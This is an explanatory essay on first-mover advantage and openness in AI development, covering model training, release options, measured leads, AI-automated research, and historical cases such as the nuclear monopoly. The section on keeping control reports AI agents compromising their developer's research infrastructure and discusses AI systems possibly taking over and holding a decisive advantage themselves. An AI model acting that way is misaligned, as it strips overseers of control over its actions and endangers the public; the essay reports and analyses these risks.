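# First-mover advantage and openness in AI development

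## What do being first and being open mean in AI development?

First-mover advantage in AI development is the benefit that a company or country gains by reaching a level of AI capability before its rivals. It may last, or it may fade as others catch up. Openness is how much AI developers disclose about their work, from research methods and training data to finished models that anyone can download. Disclosure helps rivals catch up, so developers with a valuable lead have a reason to disclose less.

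Much of the debate concerns advanced AI, which here means AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time.

### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the parameters through training. They run the model on huge quantities of data, compare its outputs with the right ones (for a language model, the next piece of text in a document), and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many times. The parameter values at the end of training are the model's weights. Anyone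 who has the weights, along with suitable software and chips, can run the model.

Training therefore needs algorithms, data and computing power. *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, gives figures for all of these for a family of five small language models. Ai2 trained the largest, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on 5.07 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then on 100 billion more that its staff had curated, then on a further 100 billion to lengthen the inputs that the model can handle. The work took about a week on 16 machines with eight Nvidia chips each, or some 21,500 chip-hours. The smallest model, a tenth of the size, needed about a day on one such machine for the main stage.

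Developers of commercial models add another long stage, called post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro by applying reinforcement learning to its existing Kimi K3 across hundreds of kinds of task, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, which is about a thousand times as many as the largest Olmicro.

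Some of these parts are easy to copy. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one laboratory's use of them does not limit anyone else's. The same holds for weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Data files are just as easy to copy if their owner shares them. Computing power is different, because a chip being used for one company's training run cannot be used for another's at the same time. Bostrom argues that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their access to computing power and data.

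The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) observes in *Clopen AI* that a published paper is often not enough to reproduce a neural network's results, because the training settings need careful tuning and laboratories use different hardware. Bostrom, discussing incentives, similarly notes that imitation takes time and effort, so the originator of an idea may have a short monopoly even after telling everyone about it.

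### Three meanings of "first"

A developer is first to a capability when it has a model that can do something no other model can, whether or not outsiders know. It is first to release when outsiders can use such a model. It is first to deploy widely when large numbers of people, firms or public bodies rely on the model in their regular work.

Long gaps can separate these events. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms. For most of that time the company had a larger model than the public did. Irene Solaiman (2023) writes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that, at the extreme, only a select group inside the developer knows that a system exists. Release also does not guarantee wide use. The newsletter Interconnects describes 2025 as a year in which many companies released open models with impressive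 test scores, but users concentrated on very few of them.

Arguments about first-mover advantage depend on what "first" means. Claims about runaway power are mostly about being first to a capability, because a laboratory could use a model that does AI research to build the next model without ever selling access to it. Claims about customers and market share are about release and deployment. Outsiders can usually determine only when a model was released.

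### Leads and decisive strategic advantage

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, usually measured in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives one way to calculate it. If the follower released a model on day *t*<sub>F</sub> that scored *s* on a common scale, and the leader first had a public model scoring *s* or higher on day *t*<sub>L</sub>, then the lag at release is *t*<sub>F</sub> − *t*<sub>L</sub>.

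Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka used. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368 by then, but that score is not part of the 93-day calculation. The calculation measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, not how long the follower will need to reach 368, which could be shorter or much longer. Some analysts therefore also report the gap in capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its own index, since January 2026. A four-month gap represents more capability when progress is faster,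 as it would be if AI began to speed up AI research.

Release dates also make the lead uncertain because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The true lead is larger than the public one if the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does, and smaller if the follower holds back longer.

The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position of superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The term comes from Bostrom, who discussed it in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is a threshold of power and doesn't correspond to any fixed length of lead. A two-year lead would fall short if rivals could still defend themselves, while a lead of weeks might be enough if the leader could do something overwhelming in that time. The threshold also depends on circumstances. In the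 EA Forum's example, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be a company, a state or an AI system acting on its own account. The definition requires only that the holder *could* dominate, so an actor might have the advantage and never use it. Ordinary first-mover advantages are much smaller. Bostrom gives the example of a firm that learns some important technology has become feasible and profits by trading on that knowledge before others find out.

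### The dimensions of openness

People often speak of open and closed AI as if there were a single switch. Bostrom describes openness instead as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees, and distinguishes these:

- **Science:** the developer publishes its algorithms, findings and ideas.
- **Source code:** it releases the programs that put those ideas into practice.
- **Data:** it shares the material that it used for training.
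- **Safety techniques:** it shares its methods for keeping AI systems under control.
- **Capabilities:** it reveals what its systems can do, including those that it has not released.
- **Goals:** it says what it is trying to build and what it plans to do with it.

This list leaves out weights, which need their own entry because "open model" now usually means a model with downloadable weights.

A developer can be open about some things and secretive about others. Krakovna separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and suggests finer divisions. A laboratory might publish the code that specifies a system's goal but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it, so that outsiders could check the goal without being able to build the system. These distinctions matter because Bostrom expects openness about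 safety and goals to be beneficial, but fears that openness about science, code and possibly capabilities could make a race between developers closer.

Solaiman, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, considers openness in terms of how much of a system outsiders can access. Based on releases between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman describes a range of six options.

| Release option | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
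|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access as time passes | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other people's programs, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
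| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights and all other components, including training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Staged release differs from the other options in the range because the developer moves through several levels of access over time. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it sold through its own apps and API before publishing the weights. A developer can cut off an API customer, but it cannot undo the release of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer also does not always control the timing. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

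### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model. In *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) groups Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as systems that users can reach only through an API. Customers send text and get text back, and the weights stay on machines the developer controls.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Running them takes a great deal of hardware, so most users will use a hosting company. In July 2026, seven providers were already offering the earlier Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Moonshot had also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code with K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

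That is still not open source in Lambert's usage, which requires the developer to release the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can study how the model was made and reproduce it. Olmicro meets this standard. Ai2 released the data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive points in training. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much of the data behind them, but not all of it.

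The distinction also depends on the licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell them freely. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a custom licence. A business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3. Lambert says bluntly that licences of this kind are not open-source licences, and Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source". Kimi K3.1 Pro also has its own licence.

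What a developer releases affects how fast rivals catch up. Open weights let a competitor run and adapt a finished model immediately, but they leave out much of what it would need to train an equally good model from scratch. A detailed paper explains the method, but the competitor still needs chips, data and months of work to use it.

### How openness and the value of a lead affect each other

How much a disclosure shortens a developer's lead depends on where the lead came from. A developer that is ahead because of a secret algorithm loses that advantage once it publishes the algorithm and others start using it, while one that is ahead because it owns more chips can publish everything and stay ahead. Openness about methods therefore makes competition depend more on computing power and data.

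The expected value of a lead also affects what developers choose to disclose. Solaiman lists competition among the reasons developers withhold training code and technical detail. Interconnects describes a market in which many customers pay for the most capable model, but the cost of a given task falls dramatically once an open model with a permissive licence can do it. A closed developer earns its premium on a task before an open model can do it, so any disclosure that shortens that period reduces its revenue. A developer that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage by winning the race would have far more than revenue to lose by publishing.

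## Could the first developer of advanced AI gain decisive power?

The argument that the first developer could gain decisive power has four steps. First, AI systems take over AI research. Second, progress speeds up, starting with the leading developer. Third, a lead of a few months grows into a large gap in capability. Fourth, the leader uses that gap to gain military, cyber or economic dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and finds versions of it in the writings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). All four steps must hold, so someone who thought each step 70% likely, given the previous ones, would put the whole chain at about 24%.

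In an older version of the argument, one project goes through an intelligence explosion by itself. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress that results when AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) links this older version to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Newer versions allow for several competitors and fairly smooth progress, so their proponents have to explain how one competitor could pull away from the others.

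### AI takes over AI research

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that by mid-August, AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation.

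In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied a great deal with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

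However, these tasks are only part of research. In OpenAI's September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck. Two months later, the company still described humans as central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

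That objection may not hold for long, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as the point when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

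### Progress speeds up for the leader

Once AI systems do the research, the supply of human experts no longer limits it. Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that progress would then depend only on how good the best AI systems are at research, because AI could also ease shortages of computing power by designing better chips. On this view, any lead could only grow.

Whether the process accelerates depends on the returns to research. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields *r* doublings in the efficiency of AI software, and that more efficient software produces proportionally more research effort from the same chips. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last until something else limits progress. If *r* equals 1, the doublings arrive at a steady pace. If *r* is below 1 because good ideas get harder to find, each doubling takes longer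 than the last, even with AI doing all the work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard whether such gains diminish with each step as a key uncertainty. They also point to work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on whether the feedback runs through software or hardware. A company can improve software using chips it already owns, while a hardware loop has to wait for new chips and factories.

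The best outside evidence on the present speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

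- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
- The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.
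- METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI research automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the parts that Anthropic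 redacted. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already passed an earlier warning threshold.

Limited computing power is the main reason to doubt that much larger speed-ups will follow. New ideas have to be tested in experiments that need chips, and making researchers faster does not create more chips. If half the time between advances is spent waiting for experiments to run, AI that does all the other work ten times faster raises the overall pace only 1.8 times, and AI that does it instantly only doubles the pace. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, uses the same reasoning to argue that if overall progress has doubled, AI must already be speeding up research work by far more than double. That may well be right, but it also means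 that the next doubling of progress will need an even larger increase in research work.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Some people, including the science fiction author and futurist Ramez Naam, remain unconvinced by runaway self-improvement, although Naam wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) before METR published its estimates. There is now good evidence for a modest speed-up from AI, but a fourfold speed-up, like the one in the example below, is still a forecast.

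### A lead of months becomes a large gap

Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a short lead could be decisive even if progress is gradual. He reasoned that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If technology in future advances 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Kokotajlo estimated a chance of 30% or more that a single project in such a world would gain the ability to dominate.

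A small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose, for example, that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, doubles every 6 months. A leader who is 3 months ahead then has 2<sup>3/6</sup> ≈ 1.41 times as much effective compute as the follower. Suppose also that at a certain threshold, AI automates enough research to make progress four times faster, so that doubling takes 1.5 months. The follower, still progressing at the old pace, reaches the threshold 3 months after the leader. By then the leader has doubled its effective compute twice more and has 4 times as much as the follower.

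If the lead is *L* months, the doubling time before automation is *D* months and automation multiplies the pace by *k*, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2<sup>*kL*/*D*</sup> when the follower reaches the threshold.

After that, both sides double every 1.5 months and the ratio stays at 4. The follower is still exactly 3 months behind, as it was at the start, but 3 months now brings a fourfold increase that would have taken a year at the old pace.

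Kokotajlo originally conflated these two measures, then withdrew a key step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The review compares two rival projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from ideas that everyone can use, like a strong wind behind both cars, the lead in time shrinks a lot while the distance grows only slightly. The leader therefore cannot count on keeping a three-year lead while the whole field speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage was still possible if one company did a large share of the important research itself, and guessed that 30% of that research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

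The example also assumes that the faster pace stays constant. If each doubling after the threshold took a fifth less time than the one before, the leader would be about 5 times ahead when the follower crossed the threshold and about 30 times ahead three months later. If each doubling took a fifth longer, the leader would be 3.6 times ahead at the crossing and 2.6 times ahead three months later. The follower is three months behind in both cases, so the returns to research determine whether a fixed lead in time becomes a growing or shrinking advantage.

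### If the follower copies, or computing power runs short

The number of chips cannot double every six weeks, so nearly all of the leader's extra gains in the example must come from better algorithms, which are the easiest part to copy. If the follower obtains a quarter of the leader's new gains as they arrive, on top of its own work, its doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, and it reaches the threshold after 1.5 months. By then the leader has doubled only once, so it is 2 times ahead instead of 4.

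A limit on computing power has a similar effect. If waiting for experiments caps the speed-up at twofold, the leader's doubling time is 3 months, and the leader is again 2 times ahead when the follower crosses the threshold.

| Assumption | Follower reaches the threshold after | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Automation brings no speed-up | 3 months | 1.41 times |
| Fourfold speed-up | 3 months | 4 times |
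| Fourfold speed-up, follower copies a quarter of the gains | 1.5 months | 2 times |
| Computing power limits the speed-up to twofold | 3 months | 2 times |
| Twofold speed-up and copying of a quarter | 2 months | 1.59 times |

With both limits in place, the leader's advantage is barely larger than it would have been without any automation.

People disagree about how much a follower could copy in so short a time. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that research may become 10 to 100 times faster without leaks and spying speeding up as much, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. A company could also stop publishing and live on investors' money for a few years. Some of this secrecy already exists. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

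Theft would defeat such precautions more thoroughly than leaks would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which requires withstanding top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to bring them to level 4 or 5. A rival that stole the leader's weights would have the leader's current model at once, provided it had the skill to run and improve it. The rival would still lack the leader's chips, so it might fall behind again.

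### Rivals who are one step behind

Even a real and growing gap might not give the leading developer decisive power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question an assumption that proponents of the dominance view seem to make, that some level of AI gives its owner power over anyone with a weaker system. If AI develops through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, an AI at level 30 might well dominate a world whose best AI is at level 15, but that does not mean it would dominate one at level 29. By the time an AI exists that could overwhelm today's armed forces, rivals may have something almost as good.

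This continuity objection is a serious problem for the claim that a short lead could be decisive. In the worked example, the leader is ahead by what would once have been a year of AI progress, and it isn't obvious that a state with next year's AI could subdue one with this year's. Kokotajlo's historical comparison also supports the objection. A 3-month lead would be worth 30 years of the Industrial Revolution only if technology in general advanced 120 times as fast as it did then, which is beyond even the top of Kokotajlo's range. Faster AI research alone would not be enough, because other technologies would also have to keep pace.

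The usual reply to the continuity objection is that an intelligence explosion would carry the leader through many levels before the follower moved. This holds if the returns to research stay high, as in the case where the leader is 30 times ahead after six months and still pulling away. It fails if the returns fall or the follower copies enough. Catching up may also be easier than pulling ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns at the frontier, while a follower can learn from the leader's finished models. So the continuity objection does not rule out a decisive advantage, but it implies that the leader would need a large and sustained acceleration, not just to be first.

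### From a capability gap to dominance

Even if the leader gets far ahead, it still has to convert better AI into a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues list ways proponents think it could do this, including new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences, cyberattacks on an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge coordinated drone swarms and very rapid growth in industrial production.

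#### Nuclear retaliation

Several states can already devastate any attacker with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner claims that the military advantage from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". This might happen in three main ways. AI could analyse sensor data well enough to find missile submarines and mobile launchers, so that the leader in AI could destroy them in a first strike. It could run defences that shoot down any surviving missiles, perhaps with thousands of interceptors for each one. Or it could break into the command systems that transmit launch orders.

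These methods would have to work almost perfectly. If 100 warheads survived a first strike and defences stopped each one independently with 99% reliability, the chance of stopping all of them would be only 37%. At 99.9% reliability, the chance would be 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city or military base. The leader could not rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent, and a shared flaw in its defences could let many warheads through at once.

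The target would also respond. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart these approaches and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. A weaker state could also automate the decision to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that such automation might appeal to states that are losing ground. Automation would make a disarming strike harder to carry out and an accidental war more likely.

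Rendall and colleagues do not think Fearon's argument settles the matter. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against ruling anything out, but it gives no reason to think a disarming strike would work, and it applies least to an AI only a few months ahead of its rivals. Nuclear retaliation remains the best reason to doubt that a modest lead in AI would let one major power dominate another.

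#### The time it takes to build physical forces

Drones, interceptors and robot factories need materials, machines, energy and sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics makes a surge in production less likely in the short term.

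The calculation used for effective compute also applies to factories. If two countries start with similar industries and AI lets each double its weapons output every six months, the country that starts three months earlier will have a stock about 1.41 times as large as its rival's. If output doubles only once a year, the figure is 1.19. The leader may be 4 times ahead in effective compute, but its physical advantage is much smaller because factories grow more slowly than software improves. Better AI could also help the leader design better weapons, but the leader would have to build them before the rival's AI reached the same designs.

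A leader short of time would therefore favour methods that need little construction. Cyberattacks are the main example, and AI models are quickly getting better at them. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have cyber capabilities that the company's safety framework classes as critical. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. A successful attack might also disable a rival for weeks without giving the attacker lasting control.

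In his review, Kokotajlo suggests a route that avoids war, in which a company gains control of its own government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". A company that did this in a nuclear-armed state would gain a nuclear deterrent rather than have to overcome one. It would then control one great power, which is far more than ordinary market leadership but less than world domination. Economic dominance would probably take longer than any of these routes, since the leader's income would have to grow faster than its rivals' for years.

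#### Keeping control of the AI

A developer gains no advantage from an AI it cannot control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion raises the risk of losing control, because fast development leaves less time for caution. Faster development makes a decisive lead more likely, but it also makes humans less likely to hold that lead.

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself. In July, after finding that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A pause of that length would use up about 15% of a 3-month lead if rivals kept going. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo was answering in 2019, now predicts very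 rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano is right, the first developer may be the first to lose control, and the AI itself might then hold the decisive advantage.

#### Knowing that the lead is large enough

A government considering a disarming strike, or an ultimatum backed by the threat of one, would need to know how far ahead it was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI power, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Better evaluation could help, but the problem seems to be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

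METR's work at Anthropic suggests how wide the uncertainty would be. After eleven weeks with internal data and the company's cooperation, METR could say only that the speed-up was about 2 times and might be 1.3 or 3. In the worked example, a leader that knew it was exactly 3 months ahead would calculate its coming advantage as 1.6 times using the lower figure and 2.8 times using the higher one. A real leader would know much less about its rival, which would be hiding its best models and perhaps using stolen ones. It would also have to predict, from effective compute, the outcome of a kind of war that nobody has fought before.

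A cautious leader might therefore have a decisive advantage and never act on it, just as the United States never used its four-year nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union. An overconfident leader might attack without having such an advantage. The rival faces the same uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis, and a state that believed it was about to lose its deterrent might sabotage the leader's data centres while it still could.

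## What happened to first movers in earlier technologies?

There has been no earlier race to advanced AI, so evidence about how much a lead helps has to come from other technologies. Most of it concerns companies that opened new markets. The American nuclear monopoly shows what happened when only one state had a powerful new weapon, and the industrial revolutions are a comparison in which change came more slowly.

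### Companies that entered a market first

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), the standard account, traces the benefits of moving first to three sources. A firm can gain technological leadership by winning a patent race or by lowering its costs through experience before rivals begin producing. It can also seize scarce assets, such as the best sites or supplies of a raw material, before anyone else wants them. Finally, it can benefit from switching costs. A customer who has trained staff on one product, or bought software to go with it, loses time and money by changing to another.

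In a 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery add network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. They also recommend being suspicious when someone claims a first-mover advantage without naming the mechanism. Technological leadership, for example, lasts only while the firm can keep its technology to itself, which is hard in a fast-moving industry.

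Coming second has benefits too. A follower can learn from the pioneer's research, sell to customers the pioneer has already persuaded to want the product, and wait to see which design wins. It may also start with newer technology, while the pioneer is reluctant to scrap its factories or undercut its own products. Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and duplicated 60% of them within four years.

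Early research found an advantage for pioneers, but much of it used databases that left out failed firms and relied on survivors' descriptions of themselves. In one of these databases, 52% of businesses said they were pioneers. For *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead used sources written while each market was young, including 450 articles and 125 books covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They measured results for the 36 categories in which they could identify the pioneer, which they defined as the first firm to sell the product. They counted a pioneer as having failed if it stopped selling under its original brand name. They also studied "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

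| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average gap was 5 years, and the typical pioneer led for only 5 years.

The comparison makes being an early leader look better than it should, because Golder and Tellis picked early leaders that were already winning. A firm can't choose to be an early leader the way it can choose to enter second. The figures for pioneers are more informative, although they depend on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis treat 3M as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they regard as the relevant market. Golder and Tellis used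 broad categories because any leader counts as a pioneer if its category is defined narrowly enough.

Market share also differs from profit, and some of the failed pioneers may have made good money before they failed. Lieberman and Montgomery report a study by William Boulding and Markus Christen in which pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

The pace of technical change seems to matter a great deal to whether pioneers keep their lead. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later entrants gained most from newer technology. In European mobile telephony, the pioneers of the 2G standard lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on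 Entrepreneurs* (2026). Samsung avoided this in memory chips by entering first in one generation after another and using the high early profits from each to pay for the next.

Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026 that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but that being first is better in some circumstances. An AI developer that releases a new kind of product first can probably expect only a few good years, unless it can do what Samsung did.

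### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. It was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan, which surrendered days later, though historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. After the war, the American nuclear monopoly made it easier for the United States to bring most of its army home while promising to defend Western Europe. But it did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and blockaded West Berlin for nearly eleven months from June 1948.

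One reason was that the United States had few bombs. It had 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, according to figures the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982. Another reason was political. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, wrote to President Truman about the fear of giving away "the gun on our hip" in negotiations. Bush replied that "there is no powder in the gun, for it could not be drawn", a line the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). Washington never tried to disarm the Soviet Union by force, so nobody knows whether it could have succeeded. But Moscow's behaviour suggests that a rival may guess when the leading country is unwilling to use its military advantage.

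The United States also tried to seize a scarce asset, uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, secretly secured 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, according to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* (2023). This slowed the Soviet bomb project considerably. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it, and the Soviets also took some from defeated Germany. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) reports that the head of the Soviet programme thought the German uranium brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

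### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists also had a strong start. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a well-equipped research community that had continental Europe's first working cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940. Soviet scientists also worked out that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons, which the Americans missed for two years until the British told them. The German invasion of 1941 interrupted this work, and as late as 1943 the project had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

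Spies gave the Soviets much more. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) describes documents released by Russian intelligence in 1992, which contain extraordinary technical detail. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. David Holloway, in the history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved them one to two years. By this estimate, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without espionage, instead of four.

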